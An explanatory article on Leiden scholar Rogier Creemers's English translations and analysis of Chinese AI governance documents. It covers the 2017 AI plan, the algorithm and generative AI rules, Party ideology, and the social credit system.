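# Rogier Creemers on Chinese AI law, governance and policy documents

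## Who Rogier Creemers is and how the translations are made

Rogier Creemers is a scholar of Chinese law and digital governance at Leiden University in the Netherlands. With colleagues, he translates Chinese government documents on technology into English, including the 2017 national AI plan and the drafts of China's rules for recommendation algorithms and generative AI. He also writes about the political and legal thinking behind these documents. The two activities are hard to separate because his explanations rest on close reading of official texts, and many readers abroad know those texts only in his and his co-translators' wording.

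Creemers studied Sinology and international relations, then earned a doctorate in law at Maastricht University in 2012 with a dissertation on audiovisual piracy in China. The publication list in his Leiden University staff profile, *Rogier Creemers*, begins with piracy, copyright and media control and moves to internet governance from about 2015. In 2017 he won a Vidi grant from the Dutch research council for "The Smart State: Big Data, Artificial Intelligence and the Law in China", a project on how the Chinese state uses data to make its administration more effective. He has also directed a Leiden Asia Centre project on China and global cybersecurity, which the Dutch foreign ministry funded.

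He began translating before he worked on AI. An earlier website, China Copyright and Media, carried English versions of Chinese media and internet rules, and DigiChina later took over material from the site, which it still files under the old name. Creemers co-founded DigiChina in 2017 at New America, a Washington think tank. Another co-founder, Graham Webster, edits it and, according to CISAC's *Graham Webster*, brought it to Stanford University in 2019. The project aims to make debates on cyber policy "factual and based on primary sources of information", according to Stanford University's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*. It had published more than 80 translations and analyses by the time of that interview.

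### Who makes the rules, and how they rank

China is a party-state, in which the Chinese Communist Party directs the government and the two work as one system of rule. The State Council is the central government's cabinet. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and data, and leads on rules for algorithms and generative AI. Creemers dates the CAC's primary authority over online content to 2014, in a comment for Webster and Toner's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, an April 2023 DigiChina collection of expert reactions.

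Chinese legal texts are ranked, but English titles such as "Measures" or "Provisions" do little to show a text's rank. Laws, passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, rank highest. Administrative regulations, issued by the State Council, come next, followed by departmental rules, issued by ministries and regulators such as the CAC.

A rule's legal rank limits the penalties it can impose. Under Article 20 of the CAC's 2023 draft on generative AI, regulators first apply the penalties in existing laws and State Council regulations. Only if those don't cover a violation can regulators use the draft's own penalties, which include a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,500 at the time). The same article also lets regulators order a company to suspend the service, which would matter much more than the fine to a company the size of Baidu.

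Most of China's binding rules written specifically for AI have this lowest rank. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a regime built "by administrative provision rather than statute", and notes that a comprehensive AI law has been in the State Council's legislative plan since 2023 but has not been enacted. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, which ranks higher, added an article on AI, though The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that it contains no detailed compliance duties. The 2017 AI plan is outside the ranking. The State Council issued it as a notice that sets goals and tasks, and its translators called it "aspirational".

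### The AI documents and their translators

Creemers shares the credit for every one of these translations:

- The 2017 AI plan, which the State Council released on 20 July 2017. Twelve days later came a full English text by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'*. The other two translators were Paul Triolo, then at the consultancy Eurasia Group, and the analyst Elsa Kania. John Costello, a fellow at New America, commented on the draft translation.
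- The CAC's draft rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that selects, ranks or prices what an online user sees. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2021), in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*, published their English on 27 August 2021, the day the CAC released the Chinese.
- The final version of those rules, in force since 1 March 2022. For Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, Creemers revised the team's earlier text to match the final Chinese, and Webster wrote a summary of the changes.
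- The CAC's draft rules on generative AI of 11 April 2023. The translators of Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, were Seaton Huang, Helen Toner, Zac Haluza and Creemers, in an order they randomised. Webster edited.

He had a smaller part in a fifth text, a model AI law that Chinese scholars drafted in August 2023 and that has no official standing. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, arranged the translation, and Kwan Yee Ng and Jason Zhou edited it. *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (Ng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) lists Creemers among three contributors. DigiChina hosted the translation as a guest translation and did not check it for accuracy.

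The credit lines do not show who worked on which article, so a reader cannot tell whether a particular phrase in the 2023 draft is Creemers's.

### How the translators work

The translators stay close to the Chinese, which sometimes makes the English unnatural, and put their own additions in square brackets. Chinese official prose often leaves out the subject of a sentence, so in the 2017 plan they write "[China] must" where the original has only the verb. Elsewhere they leave the subject out, and whole paragraphs of the plan consist of orders ("Grasp the global development trend of AI") with nobody named to carry them out. They also use brackets to clarify terms. In the 2023 draft, they add "[i.e., APIs]" after "programmable interfaces" and "[i.e., the Cyberspace Administration of China]" after an official phrase for the internet regulator.

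That second gloss is needed because the English translation of the regulator's name varies. Article 6 of the 2023 draft has "the state cyberspace and information department" and Article 7 has "the state cybersecurity and informatization department", but the Chinese is the same in both (国家网信部门). Without the original, a reader could easily think these were two agencies.

DigiChina printed the full Chinese below the English for the 2021 and 2023 drafts, so anyone who reads both languages can check the translation. In Article 20 of the 2021 draft, the Chinese deadline for platforms to cancel their registration is thirty working days before the service ends (终止服务三十个工作日前), but the English reads "within 30 working days of ceasing services". Article 12 translates 去重, the ordinary computing term for removing duplicates, as "content de-weighting". These are small slips in a long text that came out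 on the same day as the original, and neither changes what the rules are about.

The teams also sought outside corrections. The 2017 translators took responsibility for any errors and gave an address for comments. In October 2018 Webster changed "Next Generation" in the plan's English title to "New Generation", recorded the change in a note and left the unedited version online. For the 2023 draft, the editors consulted a rival translation from China Law Translate, an open-source site. Jeremy Daum, a senior fellow at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center, founded the site while working on Chinese law, according to The Wire China's *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing Is Controlling China's AI Industry* (2025).

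### One sentence worked through: Article 2 of the 2023 draft

Article 2 defines who must follow the rules on generative AI. In DigiChina's translation, they cover two categories: "research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions", and services that someone offers to the public in mainland China. The English repeats the word "to" before the second category, which separates it from the first. On this reading, the rules cover a university laboratory that trains a language model but never releases it, because the laboratory does research.

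The Chinese has a different structure, with two verb phrases separated by a comma. The first is 研发、利用生成式人工智能产品, "research, develop or use generative AI products", and the second is 面向……公众提供服务, "provide services to the public". There is no "and" between them and no second "to". The particle 的 at the end makes both phrases a single condition for the main clause, 适用本办法, "these Measures apply". A plainer English version would be "where someone develops or uses generative AI products to serve the public in China, these Measures apply". Under that reading, the laboratory is outside the rules until it opens its model to the public.

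Two verb phrases side by side can form a list in Chinese, so DigiChina's version is possible, but the rest of the draft counts against it. In Article 7, the translators treat the same construction as a condition, translating 数据包含个人信息的 as "Where data includes personal information". In Article 20, which covers firms that refuse correction or whose case is serious, the drafters used 或者 ("or") to mark alternatives within such a condition, but Article 2 has no such word.

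In her comment for the DigiChina collection, Helen Toner, one of the four translators and then a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quoted the first half of the English sentence, up to "generative AI functions". She wrote that it would be "ambitious and unusual" to hold researchers to the draft's standards. She pointed out that all the later articles concern providers of products and services, called this a "seeming contradiction", and wondered what had led to it. If the Chinese states a single condition, most of the contradiction disappears, because the draft was then about providers from its second article on and covered research only as part of providing a service.

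Several lawyers read it that way while the rules were still a draft. In *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, Sun and Zeng quote a "widely circulated translation" that matches DigiChina's word for word apart from the bracketed "mainland", and call it misleading. They argue that service to the public is "a cumulative requirement rather than a separate one". The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun wrote in a bilingual note, *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》(双语)*, that the rules apply to products "when they become services to the general public", and that internal use and scientific research seemed to fall outside them. In Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI*, lawyers at Covington & Burling also applied the words about the public to the whole sentence.

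In China Law Translate's English version, which AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) reproduces, the final rules apply only to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public". A separate sentence exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. DigiChina could still be right about the draft, because the regulators rewrote the article afterwards. They may have narrowed the rules, or they may have clarified what they had always meant after readers found the wording unclear. The lawyers' readings of the draft seem to be better evidence, and they support the single condition.

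The choice affects how one judges the regulators. *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance China as an example* (2024) treats scientific research as covered by the draft but exempted by the final rules, and takes the exemption as a sign of China's commitment to innovation. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* calls the words "to the public" an "important addition" to the final text, although 公众, "the public", was already in the Chinese draft. Either could have reached this view independently of DigiChina. But if the single-condition reading is right, the CAC conceded much less on research between April and July 2023 than these accounts suggest.

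### Where the translations go, and what they leave out

Other institutions have republished or stored DigiChina's English translations. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research body of the US Department of the Air Force, republished the translation of the 2017 plan by Creemers, Webster and colleagues in *In Their Own Words*, with thanks to DigiChina. The introduction to that edition still uses the "Next Generation" title that Webster later corrected. The Australian National University keeps copies of the 2021 and 2023 drafts in its repository. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, uses DigiChina's translation of the generative AI draft. These copies show that institutions find the translations worth storing and sharing, but they are weaker evidence that officials rely on them.

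Reused translations can mislead readers. The draft and final generative AI rules in AGORA come from different translators. DigiChina's "annotation rules" and China Law Translate's "tagging rules" are the same requirement for labelling training data, but a reader without Chinese could mistake the new word for a new policy. AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* still carries a notice that the document is "subject to change", although it is based on a copy from October 2024, fifteen months after the CAC and six other bodies issued the final version.

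Even perfect translations of every document on the list would give a partial view, because all the official ones come from the central authorities. Sun and Zeng warn that nobody can fully understand the 2023 draft from its text alone. It draws on earlier laws and on scandals familiar to a Chinese audience, and its effect depends on enforcement and on industrial policy, much of which local governments make. The Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology are also involved in AI and have their own priorities. None of these translations would show a city's subsidies for AI companies or a regulator's decision to overlook a violation.

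## The 2017 AI plan and how Western observers read it

Foreign writers still turn to the 2017 AI plan to explain what China wants from AI. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), a comment from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, opens with the plan's goal of making China the world's "primary AI innovation centre" by 2030. Creemers thought from the start that readers abroad misjudged the plan. In a short essay in August 2017, he argued that it was mainly about China's problems at home.

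### What the plan contains

The State Council set goals for three dates. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), they are:

| By | Standing in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Laws and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First system of laws and norms, plus the ability to assess and control AI security |
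| 2030 | World-leading overall, and the "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, regulations and ethical norms |

The first industry target, 150 billion yuan, was worth about $22 billion in 2017. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, cites a Tsinghua University estimate of 23 billion yuan for China's whole AI industry that year. By that estimate, the core industry had to grow more than sixfold in three years and more than fortyfold by 2030. But the foundation warns that AI is a catch-all term and that accurate estimates are very difficult. The plan also does not define "core" or "related" industries, so an official who wanted to report success could count more companies.

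The opening section gives the State Council's reasons for the plan, starting with competition. The drafters call AI "a new focus of international competition" and write that China must seize the initiative. Economic growth comes next, followed by social problems such as an ageing population and pressure on the environment. The drafters also admit that China lacks major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and has far too few leading researchers.

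Most of the plan consists of six groups of tasks, the longest of which cover research, industry and public services. The drafters want hospitals to use AI to read medical images, courts to analyse cases, and cities to manage traffic. For political purposes, they also want monitoring and early-warning systems for public security, and they expect AI to help maintain social stability because it can "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner".

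The plan has a separate group of tasks for military use, which takes up only one paragraph. Civilian and military researchers are to pass technology to each other, and AI is to support command decisions, defence equipment and "military deduction", a literal translation of the Chinese term for war-gaming. The military's share of the plan is larger than that one paragraph suggests, because the drafters also want the armed forces to share the civilian research platforms and infrastructure.

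The State Council wanted early safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots, which were closest to practical use. It also asked for research on civil and criminal liability, privacy and ways to trace responsibility. It wanted regulators to watch AI's effect on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. By the end of 2025, China had binding rules for algorithms and generative AI, but no general AI law.

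### "Not a moonshot"

Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) published three essays alongside their translation in *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*. Creemers wrote the first, "Not a Moonshot, but a Legacy of Central Planning".

Creemers begins with how the Party derives its policies, which he compares to a pyramid of champagne glasses. The top glass is the "dominant contradiction", which in Party theory is the basic tension that defines a historical period. Officials analyse this tension to identify a set of problems, and each problem breaks down into smaller ones in the layer below. They must solve all of them before the country can move on to its next stage. In mid-2017, the official contradiction was between the nation's high material needs and its lagging productivity. China's leaders had looked to science and technology to overcome it since Deng Xiaoping's time, and AI was the latest technology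 they turned to.

The dominant contradiction, at the top of the pyramid, explains less about the AI plan than the lower layers do. The phrase does not appear in the translated plan. In October 2017, eleven weeks after the essay, Xi Jinping told the Party's 19th Congress that the contradiction had changed to one between the people's growing needs for a better life and "unbalanced and inadequate development". The AI plan's targets stayed the same. They fit the new formula about as well as the old one, which suggests that the contradiction is too general to explain why the State Council chose these goals over others.

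Creemers sees the AI plan as a continuation of "informatization", China's long effort to bring information technology into government and the economy. Officials wanted informatization to improve public services and promote growth, but also to give the central government more information about what was happening in the provinces. These aims sometimes conflicted, and the results were mixed. Internet use grew quickly and some companies became enormously successful, but neglect of security and compatibility caused problems that persisted in 2017.

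Creemers expected the AI plan to have the same trouble with mixed objectives. The Apollo programme had one clear objective, to send someone to the Moon and back safely. The AI plan looked to him more like a "Santa's list", with little about how to achieve the goals except by spending money. He thought some passages were there only to placate parts of a bureaucracy that needs consensus. Two weeks later, in Digital Asia Hub's *Interview with Dr. Rogier Creemers* (2017), he compared the plan to a Christmas tree with something for every part of the administration.

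Creemers doesn't identify the passages he has in mind, but candidates are easy to find. Polar robots, for instance, appear in three separate lists, which looks more like an agency's request than a national priority.

He still took the plan seriously. Drafting such a document uses up political capital, he wrote, and he expected considerable resources to follow. He criticised foreign analysts for looking mainly at what Chinese policy meant for world affairs and for their own countries' companies. He argued that it would be an error to see the plan "merely" as a ploy for world domination, because the Chinese side was concerned with "enormous societal challenges" at home. His examples were the rising cost of healthcare in an ageing country, transport in large cities, and the accountability of civil servants. Modernising the military was one goal among others.

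The plan supports some of these examples better than others. Transport has a detailed passage. Healthcare and ageing get a good deal of space, but the drafters write about the speed, accuracy and quality of care, not its cost. The paragraph on "intelligent government" covers decision-making, risk warnings and forecasts of public demand, but not how officials behave. Creemers may have taken that example from the wider informatization agenda.

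His list also leaves out the monitoring systems, which makes the domestic agenda look gentler than it is, and he doesn't discuss the passage in which the State Council puts international competition first. The plan is still clearly about more than world domination, but the text gives less support to the stronger claim that Chinese attention "lies squarely" on domestic problems.

### What the other translators saw

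Creemers names no analyst who held the view he was attacking, and none of his co-authors held it in that form. Elsa Kania came closest, writing in her part of the brief that China's leaders see AI innovation as a core part of international competition and that China might surpass the United States. She wrote much more than Creemers about China's armed forces, which hoped to use civilian advances in "intelligentized" warfare, but added that adapting those advances for military use would not necessarily be straightforward.

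Kania and Creemers also disagreed about the quality of the plan. Kania considered it "an extensive and detailed agenda", while Creemers considered it a wish list. Both views have merit, since the plan lists specific research topics under eight areas of basic theory and eight key technologies but leaves annual schedules and the assignment of responsibilities to later documents.

Paul Triolo and Graham Webster looked at who stood to gain from the plan. They saw it as the work of a "waning" Ministry of Science and Technology, which tied AI to almost every other science programme and would house the office in charge of implementation. This fits Creemers's point about the bureaucracy but is harder to reconcile with his pyramid, because if a ministry promoted AI partly to stay relevant, the plan did not come only from an analysis of China's problems.

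Triolo and Webster also doubted that officials would lead China's AI development, because private companies had the data and could pay for the best people. They expected China to be among the world leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, but thought private firms' momentum might matter more than any government plan.

### How Creemers's view developed

In 2019, Creemers gave more weight to competition in a chapter for Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order*, published by the US Air Force's Air University Press. He still called the primary aims domestic (better government and new sources of growth), but he now listed global leadership in AI among the goals. He wrote that Beijing and Washington had both come to see AI, "rightly or wrongly", as a zero-sum contest. He expected each to reduce its reliance on the other and warned that countries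 might have to choose between Chinese and Western technology.

Creemers thought these perceptions went beyond the facts, since many of China's AI goals had not yet been achieved. Other contributors to the book were more alarmed. Lawrence Freedman, a scholar of war at King's College London, wrote in a preface that China was embarking on "a vast experiment in social control" through AI. In his chapter, Creemers reported no sign of machine learning or automated decisions in the social credit system, the usual example of such control.

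Today's large language models work across many languages, so one of Creemers's reasons for doubting China's reach abroad no longer holds. He wrote that language tools developed for Mandarin were of little use outside Greater China, and Triolo and Webster had made a similar point in 2017. The Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba have had nearly a billion downloads, according to press figures that Chatham House cites.

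Creemers turned to European governments in *The Challenge of Chinese Technology*, which he wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. His Leiden University publication list dates it to 3 March 2021. He argued that Europeans had long assumed a non-democratic country could advance only by following the West or by cheating, but that theft alone could not explain Huawei's lead in 5G patents or the progress of Chinese scientists in AI.

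He also wanted Europeans to stop viewing everything China does through "the dreary democracy-dictatorship dichotomy". Alibaba and Huawei seek foreign customers and patent income for the same reasons as Google and Apple. Yet the article contains his plainest statement of Chinese ambition: "China has decided it will become a global technology leader". By then he accepted that China had this ambition but disputed the motive Western observers saw behind it.

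In *EU/China Relations, AI and the Realities of Technology Competition*, an interview with the risk consultancy Kalavinka Advisors, Creemers said the reality of China's growing role in technical standards is "a little more prosaic" than the power grab European governments often see. He pointed out that companies earn money when a standard includes their patents, and that China still has to quadruple its income per head to reach Western European levels. The interview is undated, but it refers to the EU AI Act and US election as upcoming, which places it in early 2024.

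In the same interview, he described Europe as defending its high position in the global income distribution against a country that wants to reach "exactly those commanding heights". This seems a better argument than the one from 2017. If China's plan for prosperity at home depends on winning the most profitable industries from richer countries, then domestic development and international competition are largely the same project.

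By 2025, he was describing how the state enlists companies in that project. In *Can China's universities power it to victory in the global AI race?*, a Times Higher Education article, Packer and Huang (2025) quote him as saying that companies may make money but are also "expected to support the government in the realisation of its development goals". The threat of a crackdown gives them good reason to comply, and the government also does more than Western governments to make things easy for them. So private firms can lead in AI, as Triolo and Webster predicted, while still being expected to serve the government's plan.

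Creemers also commented on a new Chinese supercomputer for France 24, according to Leiden University's *Rogier Creemers on France 24 about China’s new supercomputer* (2026), a July notice that does not quote him or name the machine. The machine was probably LineShine, a Shenzhen system with Chinese-designed chips. LineShine entered the June edition of TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, in first place and stayed there in the next edition. Experts told Reuters, in *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), that the result might reveal more about Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency than about its place in the AI race.

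### The argument after nine years

The best recent support for the domestic reading is "AI Plus", an initiative that the State Council launched in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy and society. Its guidelines cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. They set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets measure use within China, which could meet them without having the world's best model.

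The Party's October 2025 recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) adopt AI Plus but add a competitive aim. They call for AI in industry, culture, welfare and social governance, and in the same sentence for China to seize the "commanding heights" (制高点) of AI's industrial applications, a military image that the 2017 plan also used.

Chinese companies are much closer to the 2030 goal than they were a few years ago. Packer and Huang cite a Stanford count for 2023 in which American institutions produced 61 notable AI models and Chinese ones 15. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and modify. The following month, Chatham House reported that it ranked third on the Vals Index, a ranking of AI models, behind two models from the American company Anthropic. Kimi K3 also beat leading American models in a test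 of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

That did not put China ahead overall. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* said Kimi K3 was a generation behind Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, at breaking into computer systems. It is also hard to tell how much credit the 2017 plan deserves. The State Council promised in the plan to promote open-source AI, but a private company built Kimi K3, much as Triolo and Webster had expected.

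The competitive reading is strongest in diplomacy. In the same month, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Chatham House counts all 29 founding members, including Russia, as part of the Global South. Its *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Xi told the audience AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not one country's solo. In an expert discussion of the launch in DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China called WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. Schaefer doubted that it would gain real traction without a broader membership.

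Domestic problems such as healthcare costs and city traffic do not easily explain WAICO. The 2017 plan already called for China to "promote the establishment of international AI organizations", a line Creemers does not mention in his essay of that year. His later argument about income fits WAICO better, because countries that adopt Chinese models and standards are also customers. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, makes a similar connection in arguing that open models allow Beijing to "internationalize its domestic AI strategy".

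The two readings are therefore compatible, and Creemers's word "merely" left room for both. The remaining dispute is over which aim comes first when they conflict. In 2017 the State Council made employment its first concern among AI's social effects, but Chatham House still considers job losses a possible "blind spot" for Beijing, in a country with some 320 million gig workers. If domestic welfare were clearly the priority, one would expect more progress on jobs after nine years.

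Beijing may have to make a clearer choice about open models. Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. Restrictions would lose Beijing some of the goodwill it is seeking through WAICO. In the DigiChina discussion, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin research institute, found it unclear whether officials were worried about unsafe models or about losing know-how to other countries, which would be a competitive concern.

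## Party ideology and the idea of engineering society

Creemers's domestic reading of the 2017 plan doesn't explain why China's leaders expected AI to help with problems as different as ageing, traffic and dishonest officials. He addresses this in "The Ideology Behind China's AI Strategy", an essay in *The AI Powered State* (2020), a collection from the British innovation foundation Nesta. In his view, Party ideology holds that society obeys scientific laws and that a government with enough information can therefore steer it.

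Creemers begins with the ethical principles for AI that Chinese companies and expert groups published in 2019, which read much like Western ones. A committee convened by the science ministry wanted AI to respect human rights, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence wanted it to respect privacy, dignity and freedom. Creemers thought it made more sense to ask what such words mean within Party ideology than to dismiss them as hypocrisy, which foreigners who knew how China used AI for surveillance could easily do.

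### From objective laws to AI

Creemers describes Party ideology as having several layers. Imperial rulers treated social order and harmony as the highest good. Marxism added a scientific theory of history, in which societies progress towards material abundance, and Leninism added a disciplined party to lead them there. The Party also treats its own survival as a condition for everything else, which Creemers compares to airline passengers putting on their own oxygen masks before helping others.

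After Mao Zedong's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping looked to science to help manage society as well as the economy. Qian Xuesen, a rocket engineer who became one of China's most influential scientists, explored how complex systems theory could explain the social order and help the state predict and control it. A complex system has many parts that affect one another. To control such a system, an engineer measures its condition, compares it with a target, makes a correction and measures again.

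This approach assumes that society has objective "laws" (*guilü*, 规律) like those of nature. The Chinese word refers to regularities, not legislation. If officials can discover these regularities, they can use them to engineer society, and policy questions have correct answers.

Creemers reasons that if there is only one truth, and only one party grasps it, a conflict shows that somebody has made a mistake. In this ideology, the government should educate the well-meaning majority and protect the nation from a few "enemies". Rights depend on a powerful state and apply only as long as they do not hinder its programme. On this account, the 2019 committee could sincerely endorse human rights without meaning that a citizen could use them to stop the government.

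In practice, society was too complex for the state to steer. Local governments sent unreliable reports, and departments kept their records on paper or in incompatible formats. China's leaders believe that digital technology gives them, for the first time, enough data and computing power to steer it. They expect data from smart devices to be more reliable than reports from local officials, and national databases to connect the departments' separate "data islands".

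Creemers sees a similar belief in Silicon Valley, which the technology critic Evgeny Morozov calls "solutionism", the idea that the right code and data can solve all of humanity's problems. The comparison makes the Chinese case less exotic, but it also weakens the argument that ideology explains the belief. Software executives became solutionists without Marx, Lenin or Qian Xuesen, so a government could too. Ideology explains more about who gets to decide, because the Party claims to be the only organisation that can know the truth, and no Californian company does.

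In the Nesta essay, Creemers points out that in one paragraph of its 2017 plan, the State Council wants AI both to improve public services and to help prevent unrest. Someone who thinks of society as a machine could see both as ways to keep it running smoothly, even though they look like opposite policies.

He also takes the plan's "level of detail and intricacy" as a sign of systems engineering, because its measures for research, staffing and finance support one another. This reading is hard to reconcile with the "Santa's list" description in his 2017 essay, and he does not explain the change. Bargaining between ministries could produce such a list as easily as systems theory could.

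### Where Creemers expects the approach to fail

AI depends on the quality of its data, and Creemers considers Chinese government data unreliable after decades of corruption and abuse. Companies have better data but do not want to share it, because doing so could lose them their competitive advantage and their users' confidence. He gives an example in *Social Credit And Digital Governance* (2020), a report for the research firm Gavekal. In 2018, China's central bank led the creation of the credit-rating company Baihang, in which eight private firms each took an 8 percent stake. The firms were supposed to pool their data, but the two giants, Ant and Tencent, refused.

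Automation could also threaten the Party's power. Since 1949 the Party has reserved political decisions for itself, and a system that learns and corrects itself would make some of those decisions instead. But if officials still control every decision, the faults of the existing bureaucracy may persist.

Creemers expects less trouble from AI in healthcare than in the courts. Patients, doctors and officials all want software to find a tumour if there is one, and later tests can show whether it was right. There is no such test for a criminal sentence, where a judge may have to weigh deterrence against mercy, and in a politically sensitive case the Party cares about the result. Eugeniu Han, another contributor to the Nesta collection, wrote about System 206, smart-court software in Shanghai, and raised the difficulty of challenging an AI assessment.

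The contrast works better for tasks than for whole sectors. In medicine, reading a scan is a technical matter, but deciding which village gets a doctor involves competing claims. Courts also have routine work, such as transcribing hearings, that few people would mind automating. This is consistent with Creemers's general rule that engineering works where people share a goal and understand what produces it. Where good things conflict, he thinks engineering is "highly likely to backfire". He mentions schools, where the most efficient teaching is not always the best.

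### The social credit system

Social credit looks like the Party's theory put into practice. The state records how people and companies behave, then rewards or punishes them to make them behave better. Creemers has long disputed the popular foreign account, in which AI combines each citizen's purchases, movements and social media posts into a single score. In an interview republished as MERICS's *The social credit system*, he complained of "sloppiness" in reporting that confused the government's system with Sesame Credit, a private scoring scheme run by Ant.

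The system he describes consists mainly of databases and blacklists. A government department lists an offender, other agencies add their own penalties, and the offender stays on the list until the matter is put right. The Supreme People's Court runs the harshest list, which covers people and businesses that do not comply with court judgments. Those on it cannot buy air or high-speed rail tickets and have difficulty borrowing. A 2016 national catalogue has around 400 categories of information, about 80 percent of which concern businesses. All the information comes from government, and some local offices still compile it by hand on paper.

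In *How Orwellian Is Chinas Social Credit System?*, an essay for the magazine Schweizer Monat, Creemers called the system an "amplification device" for existing laws. It adds to the consequences of breaking a rule after a court or regulator has found a violation. For example, facial recognition cameras in Shenzhen catch jaywalkers, who can end up on a blacklist after five offences. Creemers argues that the cameras would be there even without the social credit system. Leiden University's announcement of the essay, *Rogier Creemers in Schweizer Monat about China's social credit system* (2021), repeated the claim he was correcting, that a person caught jaywalking gets a low score.

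Dev Lewis of Digital Asia Hub, who wrote the Nesta chapter on social credit, also found blacklists and no scores in the national schemes. Official data showed that 2.2 million people and 1.3 million firms were added to blacklists between June 2018 and May 2019, while 1.56 million people and 813,000 firms were removed. Some cities did give scores. In Xiamen and Fuzhou, residents could sign up for a score out of 1,000 and earn benefits such as cheaper subway rides, and a low score brought no direct punishment. Only 5 percent of Xiamen's population and 21 percent of Fuzhou's had registered.

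In *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, Drinhausen and Brussee (2021) likewise concluded that the plan never included a single score for individuals. They found that government bodies still had difficulty sharing data.

Creemers's Gavekal report qualifies Lewis's claim that national schemes involve no scoring. The claim holds for individuals, but since 2019 a national rating has sorted 33 million businesses into four classes, from excellent to poor. Scoring in Rongcheng, in Shandong province, is also stricter than in Lewis's two cities. Each person starts with 1,000 points, and the city's catalogue lists 150 ways to gain credit and 570 ways to lose it. A person loses 10 points for abusing a dog and 100 for burying someone in an oversized grave. The city also collects information from neighbourhood volunteers.

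The same report weakens Creemers's claim that social credit cannot create new offences. Officials in Zhejiang province planned to punish people for changing jobs too often, although frequent job changes are legal. The claim therefore describes the national design better than local practice. In 2020 the central government moved to bring the two closer together by restricting blacklists to serious breaches of existing rules and requiring officials to notify people before listing them. In 2025 the central Party and State Council offices issued new opinions on improving the system. Backer (2025) calls them the first major conceptual document on social credit in over a decade.

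Social credit fits the aims in Creemers's account of ideology much better than it fits the means. The state wants to correct behaviour by collecting information, but it uses fairly crude technology. Creemers explains that the Party wants control and so is "unlikely ever" to give machine-learning algorithms its officials' power to decide. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a belief in scientific government can explain any decision to automate and the Party's wish for supremacy can explain any decision not to.

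His prediction about algorithms is easier to test, and China's Covid-19 health codes come close to contradicting it. Ant and Tencent developed these phone apps under State Council direction. The apps combined users' answers with government data to produce a green, yellow or red code. A yellow code meant seven days of quarantine and a red code fourteen, and users complained that they could not appeal. Creemers describes this as algorithmic decision-making. His healthcare argument may explain why the Party accepted it, since controlling an epidemic was a clear and widely shared goal.

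The use of the codes in Henan province supports his point about control, because the automated system gave local officials a new way to exercise power. Officials there manipulated certain people's codes to stop them from gathering to protest, as Creemers and the media scholar Haiqing Yu recount in their introduction to *Automating Governance in China?* (2025). The Party punished the officials with demotions and demerits but did not treat the matter as a crime.

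### Courts and local government

Creemers's edited books look more closely at what officials build. He edited *The Emergence of China's Smart State* (2023) with Straton Papagianneas and Adam Knight. The book assesses how far the government has achieved its digital goals, with chapters on subjects including semiconductors, financial technology and Shenzhen's industry. Creemers and Jamie Horsley wrote the chapter on the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

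The chapters most useful for understanding the idea of engineering society cover the gap between central plans and local results. In a review of the book, Zhang (2024) reports that Genia Kostka traces this "implementation gap" to differences in local institutions, capacity and relations with business. Some high-tech projects failed because state investment did not last. Papagianneas and Knight found a similar gap in social credit and smart courts. Provincial high courts test AI tools with companies such as Alibaba and iFlytek but lack a coherent legal framework for using them. Papagianneas and Knight conclude that technology cannot replace human discretion.

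These findings point to a more ordinary obstacle, in addition to those in the Nesta essay. A city may lack the money or skill to make a system work, even where everyone agrees on the goal and the Party has no objection.

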